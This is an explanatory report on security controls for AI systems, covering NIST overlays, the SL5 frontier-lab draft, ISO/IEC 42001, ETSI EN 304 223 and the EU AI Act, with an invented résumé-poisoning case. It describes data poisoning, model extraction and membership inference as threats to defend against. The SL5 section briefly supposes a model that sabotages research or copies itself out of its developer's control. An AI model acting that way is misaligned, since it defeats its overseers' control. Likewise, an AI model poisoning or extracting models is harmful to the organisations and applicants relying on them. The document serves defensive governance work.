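| AC-6 least privilege | Yes | Continuous | Apply it to services, models and pipelines as well as people |
| CM-2 baseline configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Record AI libraries, data and pipeline settings, and model files |
| CM-4 impact analyses | Yes | Continuous | Check whether a small change alters the model's behaviour |
| RA-5 vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Continuous | Scan AI components, at stated times |
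| SA-11(2) threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | No | Training, deployment | Keep the threat analysis current for the model, data and tools |
| SA-15(1) quality metrics | No | Training, deployment | Set measures that a model should meet before release |
| SA-15(8) reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Carry lessons over from earlier AI systems |
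| SC-5(3) denial-of-service detection and monitoring | No | Deployment, maintenance | Watch for harmful inputs and runaway retraining |
| SC-7(10) prevent exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Stop people from extracting the model or its training data |
| SI-3(8) detect unauthorised commands | No | Continuous | Check incoming data for hidden system commands |
| SI-4(2) automated tools for real-time analysis | Yes | Continuous | Monitor for poisoning, evasion and extraction |

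NIST did not change the wording of any of the eleven controls. It set a parameter in RA-5 and wrote new guidance for all eleven. The outline therefore adds requirements only by setting that parameter and selecting six extra enhancements. The rest is advice on how to read existing controls.

It also names 48 further controls and enhancements that might go into the finished overlay, but gives no guidance on them. SI-10 and SR-4 are both on that list, so the hiring firm has no guidance yet on two of the controls it chose against poisoned résumés. The firm would also need guidance to apply another candidate, SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. It can insist on certain file formats, but it can't limit applications to people it already trusts. It would have to decide at which later step to treat a source as trusted, such as the move from the applicant database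 to the training set.

### Three of the controls in detail

Each worked example gives the control's number and name, whether the control is in the moderate baseline, the phases it applies to, any assumptions, the tailoring, and the identifiers of related attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

For AC-6, NIST assumes that the organisation may manage access to the AI system through the same service it uses for everything else. The guidance covers programs as well as people, and NIST expects permissions to change over a model's life. In the hiring firm, the training pipeline needs to read résumés and hiring results only during the few hours of retraining in each round. The firm could grant the pipeline's account access when retraining starts and withdraw it when the new version is finished. Someone who stole the account's password between retrainings could not then use it to read the data. The text of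 AC-6 is unchanged, but a firm that thought only about employees would probably have left that access in place all year.

RA-5 requires an organisation to look for known vulnerabilities in its systems, usually with software that compares installed components against a public list of flaws. NIST fills in the control's blank for frequency with "at deployment", after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The hiring firm still has to choose an interval and decide whether retraining counts as a significant change. For example, it might scan after each retraining and also once a month.

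NIST's guidance on RA-5 mentions short-lived computing resources, which affect when the scan has to run. If the firm rents extra servers for six hours to retrain its model, a scan on the first of the month will probably miss them. The scan has to run while the servers exist, or cover the template from which the firm creates them. A well-timed scan can find an outdated machine-learning library with a published flaw, but it can't find a model that has learned to prefer an odd phrase, because no public list contains that flaw.

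SC-7(10) is meant to keep information from leaving the system. For an ordinary database, a firm might block large transfers to unknown addresses. NIST is also concerned with information that leaves through normal use of the model. If someone used a recruiter's account to build a copy of the model from its scores, the traffic would look legitimate because every request would go to the right server over an approved connection. To interrupt this, the firm could limit how many résumés one account can score in a day and show recruiters a ranking instead of exact scores.

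Personal data can leak in the same way. A model sometimes gives more extreme scores to records it was trained on than to similar records that were not in its training data. Anyone who can spot the difference may be able to tell that a particular person once applied. NIST suggests testing for such leaks, and especially for places where an attacker could add data that makes later extraction easier. It lets the organisation decide how often to test, based on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system.

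The hiring firm should apply SC-7(10) in every phase. NIST applies the enhancement only to deployment and maintenance, suggesting that a leak may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. But the firm's training set contains the same names and work histories as its live database, so a leak during training would be just as harmful. Retraining after each hiring round is probably "maintenance", though NIST's outline doesn't yet define its phases.

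### An overlay for defence against states

NIST's outline is for organisations where a failure would do moderate harm. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and assumes that a powerful state will try to steal or sabotage those models. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. That report set out security levels according to the attackers a developer should be able to withstand.

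The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of the draft in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as special buildings, new hardware and staff vetting.

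Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers have skills well ahead of anything known publicly and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Their main target is a company close to automating its own AI research, because a stolen model could then speed up the thief's research too. The draft covers model weights, research and software, as well as model inputs, which an attacker could poison, and outputs, which an attacker could use to build an imitation. It also counts a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures written specifically for it.

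The developer keeps its research on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", smaller areas for the systems that handle the weights directly. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave protects the weights even if the other defences fail. For example, using invented figures, a one-terabyte model file contains 8 trillion bits and would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave over a link limited to 1 million bits per second. The hiring firm tries to detect anyone extracting its model, whereas a developer at this level assumes that it may not notice and makes theft slow enough to fail anyway. The drawback is considerable, because the limit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, as Thiergart and colleagues admit.

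The format differs slightly from NIST's. Each entry reproduces the original control and NIST's discussion word for word, then adds parameter values and "supplemental guidance". The group chose an overlay because SP 800-53 is well tested, many organisations already use it, and an overlay shows what has changed from the original. The draft covers only part of what SL5 needs. A complete version will build on the US defence department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates other baselines, so a developer will eventually have to read several layers together.

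### Screening data that nobody can screen reliably

AC-4 can be extended to training data by filling in a parameter, without changing the control's text. The control requires an organisation to enforce its rules on where information may flow, and has a blank for the rules themselves. NIST's examples include blocking outside traffic disguised as internal traffic. For AI systems, Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with a rule that all external data must enter a staging area, where only data that passes screening moves on and the rest stays in quarantine. In the guidance, they also require the staging area to be physically separate from internal systems.

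AC-4(15) requires an organisation to screen information moving between security domains for "unsanctioned information" and to block any it finds. NIST's discussion gives malicious code as an example. The SL5 draft fills in the control's blank with "adversarial content", meaning attempts to poison a model, get around its restrictions or fool it with crafted examples. The screening applies to anything a model might take in, including text, images, code and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data.

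In the same entry, Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and their draft covers only adversaries of that kind. They still require the screening, tell developers to invest in better detection, and list the feasibility of detection among their open questions.

An invented example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a developer collects a million documents, of which 100 are poisoned. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 90 poisoned documents, misses ten and flags 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents is poisoned. A stricter threshold would catch more poisoned documents but give reviewers more clean ones to read. A skilled attacker would also test documents against similar detectors beforehand, so the detection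 rate would fall below 90 per cent.

Human review can't close this gap, because AC-4(9) applies it only to data that the automatic screening has quarantined. Documents that the detector missed never reach a reviewer, and a developer may review only a sample of the quarantined data. The draft's overview suggests a stricter rule, under which external data stays in staging until it has been through both automatic detection and human review. Developers could build different systems depending on which passage they follow, so the group should resolve the difference in the next version.

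Requiring screening is still reasonable even though it doesn't fully work. The staging area gives a developer one place to install a better detector when someone invents one, and a record of what came in and when. Screening also stops careless attackers. But an entry of "AC-4(15) implemented" in a security plan doesn't show that the training data is clean.

CM-7(5) is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. This enhancement lets a system run only software on an approved list. In the weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues allow only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and they forbid interactive coding, where a researcher types commands and runs them immediately. Applying this rule everywhere would make research very slow, so outside the enclaves AI models may write and run their own experiments in confined environments with few privileges.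 The draft sets no parameter values for CM-7(5), so each developer decides which programs to approve and how often to review the list.

The hiring firm could adopt the staging area by holding new applications in a separate store, which the training pipeline can't read, until the input check has run. This would be stronger than a check inside the pipeline, because a fault in the pipeline could not cause the check to be skipped. The firm doesn't need a shielded building or a network cut off from the internet, and its public portal rules out such a network anyway.

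### Ranking outcomes instead of specifying controls

An overlay doesn't show an organisation which controls to start with. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft also known as the Cyber AI Profile or IR 8596, addresses this by prioritising the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as "legal, regulatory, and contractual requirements" being understood and managed. Each outcome is rated separately for securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A rating of 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress does not mean low. For example, knowing which of an organisation's services depend on AI is rated 1 for securing AI systems, 2 for defence and 3 for resisting attacks. The profile lists related SP 800-53 controls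 as references but leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The hiring firm could use them to decide what to discuss first, and would then need the catalogue and an overlay to decide what to do.

### Old controls or new ones

NIST's case for extending SP 800-53 is mostly practical. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software, and many organisations already use the catalogue. NIST has also published procedures for assessing each control. A new AI catalogue would need its own procedures and assessors who knew how to apply them. Organisations would also have to use it alongside SP 800-53, because the model still runs on ordinary servers. NIST (2025) made the same point when it announced the webinar, telling organisations they did not have to start from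 scratch.

AC-4 supports this view. People associate this control with firewalls, but it can be used against poisoned training data if an organization fills in the blank in its text differently. The hiring firm also found all four of its controls against poisoned résumés in the existing catalogue.

There are two good arguments on the other side, one of them from NIST's own staff. Megas and colleagues write that flaws in AI systems tend to be harder to find, verify, diagnose and document than flaws in other computer systems, and that some are hard to fix because they are part of the model or its training data. Ordinary vulnerability management relies on finding a known flaw and installing a patch. If the hiring firm's model prefers an odd phrase, there is no patch, so the firm has to find and remove the bad records, retrain the model and test it again. RA-5 doesn't indicate that any of this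 is needed.

The other argument is that old controls can be broadened until their names are misleading. SC-5(3) covers detecting denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. NIST's guidance for predictive AI also applies it to data that corrupts the model's data and to altered inputs that reduce the model's performance. Someone looking for protection against crafted résumés would not think to look under denial of service. And because the new meaning appears only in the guidance, a firm that watched only for floods of requests could probably still pass an assessment of SC-5(3).

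NIST's template has a place for controls from outside SP 800-53, and NIST asked reviewers of the outline to point out gaps that might need them. Thiergart and colleagues also had to go outside the catalogue for their rules on constructing a secure building. That gap has little to do with AI, since the rules come from US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

Extending the catalogue looks like the better choice for now. The hardest problem in both overlays is recognising poisoned or crafted data. A new control that required this would run into the same difficulty as AC-4(15), because there is no reliable method for doing it and a catalogue can't supply one. NIST could improve its overlay more by putting some of its advice into parameters and control wording, where assessors would have to check it.

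One candidate is Kressel and colleagues' rule that a model needs the same protection as the sensitive information it was trained on. None of the eleven worked examples includes this rule, but the hiring firm can write it into its own version of AC-6 without waiting for NIST.

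## Justifying which controls are included and left out

The hiring firm now has a list of controls, but an outsider would want to know why it chose those and left out others. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, give their reasons in a statement of applicability, which ISO/IEC 27001 also requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that build AI systems and those that only use them, and it covers harm to people and society as well as security. National standards bodies have adopted the text, including the Bureau of Indian Standards (*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, 2024) and Slovenia's SIST (*Information technology*, 2026).

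### The steps in clause 6.1.3

Clause 6.1.3 is about risk treatment. The organisation has to:

1. Choose treatment options for its risks.
2. Determine all the controls it needs to carry out those options, and compare them with the list in Annex A to see whether it has omitted any.
3. Consider the Annex A controls that are relevant to the options.
4. Identify any further controls it needs that are not in Annex A.
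5. Consider the guidance in Annex B on implementing the controls.
6. Write the statement of applicability.
7. Write a risk treatment plan.

Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes how StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's products, chose its risk treatment options. StackAware shared some of the risk of copyright lawsuits by relying on OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal costs. To reduce the risk of its sensitive information reaching other customers, it told staff to opt out of training on their inputs wherever possible, and it bought a version of ChatGPT that doesn't train on inputs. It accepted a small remaining risk that OpenAI might act differently.

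The hiring firm has already decided to reduce the risk of poisoned résumés and picked four controls from the NIST catalogue, so it can now compare them with Annex A. Recording where training data came from (SR-4) corresponds to A.7.5, data provenance. Testing a new model before release (CM-3(2)) corresponds to A.6.2.4, verification and validation. The check on incoming data (SI-10) partly corresponds to A.7.4, data quality. Nothing in Annex A requires the firm to keep an earlier version of the model (CM-2(3)), although the guidance in Annex B suggests documenting a plan for going back to one. CM-2(3) is therefore an additional control, which the standard allows organisations to design themselves or take from any existing source.

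The comparison can also lead the firm to add a control. A.8.3 requires a way for people outside the organisation to report harm from the AI system. The firm didn't think of this when it traced the attack, because a reporting channel would not stop anyone from uploading a poisoned résumé. But an applicant who suspects the ranking is unfair might be the first to notice that something is wrong, so the firm adds A.8.3 to its list.

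### A check for omissions

Organisations use Annex A to catch this kind of oversight, and the standard states that they don't have to use every control in it. The order of the steps also matters, because a firm that started with Annex A and looked for a risk to match each entry would probably never have found CM-2(3). Nothing in the list would have prompted the firm to consider it.

An organisation may still choose to use every control, as StackAware did, and a small company might reasonably prefer that to arguing over exclusions. The organisation still has to give reasons, because the statement must justify inclusions too. If it only writes "We included everything", a reader can't tell which risk a control is meant to reduce or what would go wrong without it.

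Excluding some controls would not reduce a firm's obligations, because the main clauses of the standard impose the same requirements. These controls include A.2.2, which requires an AI policy, A.3.2, which requires defined roles, and A.5.2, which requires a process for assessing the system's effects on people.

### What Annex A contains

Annex A has 38 controls under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | Example |
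|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data the system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Decide when to keep event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
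| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep to the system's intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners |

The standard has ten written objectives under nine headings, because A.6 has one for managing development and another for the stages of the life cycle. People often count only nine, one for each heading. Summaries of the annex can also get control titles wrong. For example, Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* gives A.2.3 the title "AI roles and responsibilities", but in the standard A.2.3 is about how the organisation's other policies relate to AI. Anyone preparing a statement of applicability should copy the control titles from the standard.

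The list contains very little technical security. Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something, sometimes along with other work. None requires encryption, backups, a protected network or limits on who can replace a model. The controls that come closest to technical security are those on event logs, monitoring, testing and data.

A NIST comparison shows the same thing. It matches a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks separate from the seven-step process for federal systems. One outcome in the framework is that an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. NIST matches this outcome to seven controls in the draft, covering roles, other policies, impact assessment, objectives for development, objectives for use, design documents and data management. A firm could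 implement all seven without restricting which employees can download the model.

Annex B lists data poisoning and model theft as examples of threats that an organisation should identify. However, the organisation doesn't have to justify in its statement of applicability which parts of that guidance it follows. The hiring firm could include A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, and watch only for crashes and slow responses. Its statement would look the same if it also monitored for poisoning.

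### Adding ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27090

Organisations usually fill this gap with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Its own Annex A has 93 controls, according to PrecisionTech, a vendor. Of these, 37 are organisational, eight concern people, and the other 48 are physical or technological. The standard shares a structure with ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm can run one set of audits and management reviews for both. ISO/IEC 42001 recommends combining them where an organisation wants to treat security thoroughly.

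The hiring firm could write a single statement with 131 entries, 38 from one annex and 93 from the other, followed by its additional controls. Some entries overlap. For example, both annexes have a control on roles, and one procedure may satisfy both. Other entries help with problems that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. Control 5.3 separates conflicting duties, as AC-5 does in the NIST catalogue. Control 5.12 requires a firm to classify information by how much protection it needs, so the hiring firm can put the model file in the same class as the résumés used to train the model.

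The requirements differ in a few places, as a comparison with the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* shows:

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consider | Consequences of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability | Consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies |
| Does the statement have to show whether each control is in place? | Yes | No |
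| Who approves the plan and the residual risk? | Risk owners | Designated management |

A combined statement should meet the stricter requirement in each case. The firm should therefore record whether each AI control is in place, even though ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this. The head of recruitment, who accepted the remaining risk of poisoned résumés, can give both approvals if management has designated them for that role.

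The controls in ISO/IEC 27001 are for information security in general, so the firm still needs advice on attacks specific to AI. ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO published in October 2026, provides some. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) is the project page for the British edition. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide on a specialist website, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining the attack, its possible effects, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to assets and to stages of the life cycle.

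ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so the hiring firm can use it as a source of additional controls in step 4 but doesn't have to account for every suggestion. It is too new for anyone to know how well its advice works in practice. IsecT criticises it for concentrating on deliberate attacks from outside and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. If that is right, the firm has to look for the neglected risks itself.

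### Three rows from the hiring firm's statement

The standard gives two grounds for leaving a control out: it isn't necessary according to the risk assessment, and it isn't required by law or another outside requirement. An organisation should check both, because a control may be legally required even when the risk is low, or necessary even when no law mentions it.

The following rows are invented. Assume that the firm hires only for its own vacancies.

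| Control | Decision | Justification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Included | The risk of poisoned résumés scored 12, and the limit is 8. If the firm knows which application and hiring round each training record came from, it can remove bad records and retrain. | In place for new records; sources missing for older ones |
| A.10.4 Customers | Excluded | The firm doesn't supply the model, its scores or any related service to anyone else. The risk assessment found no risk that needs this control, and no law or contract requires it. Review before offering screening to other companies. | – |
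| A.7.4 Quality of data | Excluded | Not applicable. Applicants write their own résumés, so the firm doesn't control the data. | – |

The provenance row lists a risk, how the control reduces it, and the problem with the older records. Someone deciding whether to rely on the control can see that the firm might not be able to trace poisoning from two years ago.

The exclusion of A.10.4 is sound because an auditor could check the facts it depends on, such as by looking for contracts with other employers or for accounts on the scoring service that belong to people outside the firm. The applicants are affected by the system but aren't its customers, and the firm deals with them under other controls, such as A.8.3. The row also includes the change that would make the reason for exclusion out of date.

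An auditor should reject the exclusion of A.7.4. Under this control, the firm must set requirements for the data it uses and make sure the data meets them. Applicants write their own résumés, but the firm decides which records go into the training set, so it can hold back suspicious ones. The exclusion also contradicts the firm's risk record, in which poisoned training data scored above the limit. If the firm believes its SI-10 check already deals with the problem, it should mark A.7.4 as included and refer to that check.

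The firm also can't justify the exclusion by arguing that bad data would do it little harm, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to consider the consequences for applicants too.

### What a reader can infer

A customer or auditor can learn from a good statement which controls the organisation considers necessary, why it needs them and which controls it decided to leave out. According to a note in ISO/IEC 42001, the statement has to reflect all identified risks and the controls for them. A reader with access to the risk record can therefore check the statement for risks that have no control and controls that address no risk.

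The statement doesn't show how a control works or how well it works. "A.7.4 included" could mean a careful comparison with earlier hiring rounds or a check that each file opens. Those details belong in the control descriptions and, in US practice, the system security plan. A control that is in place may still fail, and the standard's definition includes the caveat that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

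*ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), by the audit firm BARR Advisory, lists what auditors look at during certification, which has its own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. They check that the organisation has adopted the necessary controls, had good reasons for omitting others and documented any additional ones.

When time is limited, it makes sense to check the entries marked "not applicable" first. If the hiring firm wrongly includes a control, it wastes some effort, but someone will probably notice the mistake when they try to implement or test the control. If the firm wrongly excludes one, nobody writes a procedure, collects evidence or runs a test for it, so the mistake can last for years.

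"Not applicable" is also vague. It may mean that the thing the control protects doesn't exist, that the risk is below the limit, that a supplier is supposed to handle it, or that nobody has got round to it. The last is never a reason to exclude a control, and neither is the third, since the organisation still has to manage the supplier. It helps to ask what fact would have to change for the control to apply. A.10.4, for example, would apply if the firm started screening for other companies. If nobody can name such a fact, the control has probably been left out without a good reason.

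### When the scope is too narrow

An organisation can honestly justify every row of its statement and still produce one of little use, because it sets the scope of its own management system. Suppose the hiring firm limits the scope to "operation of the résumé-scoring service". That leaves out the data science team, which retrains the model. The firm can then exclude both controls on managing development (A.6.1.2 and A.6.1.3), the one on design documents (A.6.2.3) and the one on managing development data (A.7.2), because nobody within the scope develops anything. A.7.4 still applies, but only to the résumés that the model scores. All 38 entries are complete and accurate, but the statement doesn't cover the training set, where the poisoning happens.

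ISO/IEC 42001 makes it fairly easy to limit the scope to part of a company. "The organization" then means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation setting its scope to consider how its activities connect with and depend on those of other organisations. The matching clause in ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't include this requirement.

An auditor could still object, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control relevant products and services from outside, and within this scope the data science team is effectively an outside supplier. The firm would have to show how it checks each new model it receives. Checking models is much weaker than controlling the training data, but it would bring the test with paired résumés back into the statement.

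A narrow scope can also be reasonable, such as when a company with twenty AI systems starts with the riskiest one. The reader should check the scope before reading the rows, and compare it with a diagram of how data moves through the system. In the hiring firm's diagram, the line from the applicant database to the training pipeline would cross the edge of the scope, and the statement would have no row for what happens outside it.

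## Minimum requirements set by standards and law

The hiring firm set its own ratings, limit of 8 and scope. If it had initially rated résumé poisoning 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact, the score would have been 6, and the firm could have accepted the risk without adding any controls. A fixed minimum removes that option because it consists of requirements an organisation must meet whatever its risk assessment concludes. These requirements come from laws that apply to the organisation, its contracts or standards it claims to conform to.

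In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which sets minimum requirements for organisations that build or run AI systems. It does not apply to academics whose systems are only for research. ETSI and NIST use "baseline" differently. An organisation can remove a control from a NIST baseline if it explains why, but ETSI provides no procedure for removing a requirement.

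### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

ETSI groups 13 principles into five phases of a system's life and divides the principles into 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A provision that contains both words counts as a "shall" in the table.

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
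| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
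| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. An organisation that chooses to comply must follow every "shall", as Burges Salmon's *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* explains of the UK code behind the standard. The 23 recommendations are easier to skip, but some matter a lot. Under principle 12, the hiring firm must log what users and the system do, but ETSI only recommends analysing the logs for signs of poisoning, so the firm could conform without anyone reading them.

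ETSI assigns most provisions to particular roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. The hiring firm fine-tunes its model, runs it and controls the applicant data, so it is a Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian. Its recruiters are End-users.

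The applicants don't clearly have a role. They don't use the model, and ETSI defines "Affected entities" as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes applicants, who are directly affected. The wording is probably a drafting error, but it was carried over from the UK code into the European standard. The firm should still treat applicants as affected entities, particularly because ETSI recommends supporting affected entities after an incident.

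The firm's four controls against poisoned résumés correspond to provisions of different force.

| The firm's control | Closest ETSI provision | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10, checking data before training | Check and sanitise data, and repeat this when revising the model after user feedback or continuous learning | Shall |
| CM-3(2), testing a new version | Test every model for security before releasing it to operators or users | Shall |
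| CM-2(3), keeping earlier versions | Make sure a known good state can be restored | Should |
| SR-4, provenance | Document the sources of training data, including data for fine-tuning | Should |

The firm would therefore have to check its data before each retraining even if poisoning had scored 6. However, ETSI doesn't specify what the check should look for, so a check that only removes damaged files might be enough.

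### Threat modelling and the risks left over

ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. It recommends reviewing the threat model regularly and covering attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). A firm that analysed its threats but never considered poisoning would therefore have ignored only a recommendation.

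The duty is firmer when settings change. Threat modelling has to address any security risk that arises from adding or updating a setting, at any stage of the system's life. If the hiring firm loosened its input check so that fewer résumés went to a reviewer, it would have to analyse that change before relying on it. Developers also have to manage the risks of functions they don't need. For example, if the parser could also interpret photographs, the firm would have to deal with attacks through images even though it only wants text.

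System Operators must then apply controls to the risks they found, but they may consider cost and their own risk tolerance. The firm can therefore still use its limit of 8 while meeting ETSI's minimum. ETSI requires the firm to analyse and treat its risks, but lets it decide much of how far to go.

ETSI acknowledges that some risks will remain. In the ISO cycle, a risk owner can accept such a risk and file the record. ETSI also requires Developers to tell System Operators about AI security threats they cannot resolve, so that the operators can include them in their own threat models. System Operators must then pass the information on to End-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do about it.

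The hiring firm's head of recruitment accepted the risk that attackers would use ordinary phrases that the input check misses. Under ETSI's rule, the firm would have to tell the recruiters about this risk. Telling them is useful because a recruiter may be the first to notice several weak candidates with similar wording near the top of the list. The firm doesn't need to reveal the check's exact thresholds, which would help an attacker if the message leaked.

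When an outside company is responsible for a risk, ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the operator get assurance that the company can deal with it. An operator that buys a model has little other protection against a hidden trigger in it.

### Inventories and records

Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including the dependencies and connections between them. They also need processes and tools to track, authenticate, secure and manage versions of these assets. The hiring firm would have to add these connections to its existing asset list, including the one that carries résumés from the applicant database to the training pipeline.

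ETSI requires Developers to keep a clear audit trail of the system's design and of their plans for maintaining it after deployment. It recommends that this documentation include the sources of training data, the system's intended scope and limitations, its guardrails (limits on what it may output or do), how long to retain data, how often to review the system and how it might fail. A Developer that gives model components to others must also publish cryptographic hashes so that recipients can verify the components.

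The rules are stricter for training data from public sources. Developers have to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a page contained poisoned text in March, the Developer can check whether it collected the page that month.

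This stricter rule doesn't obviously cover the hiring firm's résumés, which come from members of the public but are not publicly available. ETSI's reason for the rule applies equally to them, so the firm should keep the record it chose under SR-4, which covers applications and hiring rounds.

The provisions on prompts overlap confusingly. Principle 2 requires an audit trail that includes prompt management throughout the system's life, while principle 8 only recommends a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. If the firm's parser is a language model, someone who read only principle 8 could conclude that the log was optional. Keeping one is safer, because changing one sentence in the parser's instructions could alter what the scoring model receives.

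### How the UK code became a European standard

ETSI's principles began as British government policy. In 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted on a draft with 12 principles. Its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, 80 per cent of which supported the plan. The government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which has 13 principles, in January 2025. The code was voluntary, and the government intended from the start to use it for a global standard at ETSI.

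In April 2025, ETSI published almost the same provisions in a technical specification, TS 104 223, under the title it later used for the European standard. The two differ most in their references. The specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, a software toolkit, and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It was unclear what conforming to all of these would have meant. The European standard lists them as background reading, and conformity doesn't depend on them.

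ETSI adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK, the UK also planned to align its code with the new version. An organisation that followed the code in early 2025 should have little to redo.

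### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest rules, other than outright bans, for systems it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists employment among the high-risk uses, and the Act specifically mentions filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. These rules therefore cover the hiring firm if it uses its system in the EU. The firm would probably count as the system's provider, which has most of the duties, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. The rules apply even if the firm is based outside the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

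Article 9 requires a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of what it learns once the system is in use. It must then adopt measures to address these risks and judge the residual risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Before running the test with paired résumés, the hiring firm should therefore decide how large a difference in scores will block a release.

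Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article should cover applicants who put an odd phrase in their résumés to change their scores, because they are authorised to submit résumés but not to alter how the model scores them. It is less clear whether the article covers a recruiter who falsifies results, because an employee isn't obviously a "third party".

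The same article also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring firm mostly learns about candidates whom the model ranked highly, since the others rarely get interviews. A mistake in the ranking can therefore persist for several rounds even if no one tampers with the data.

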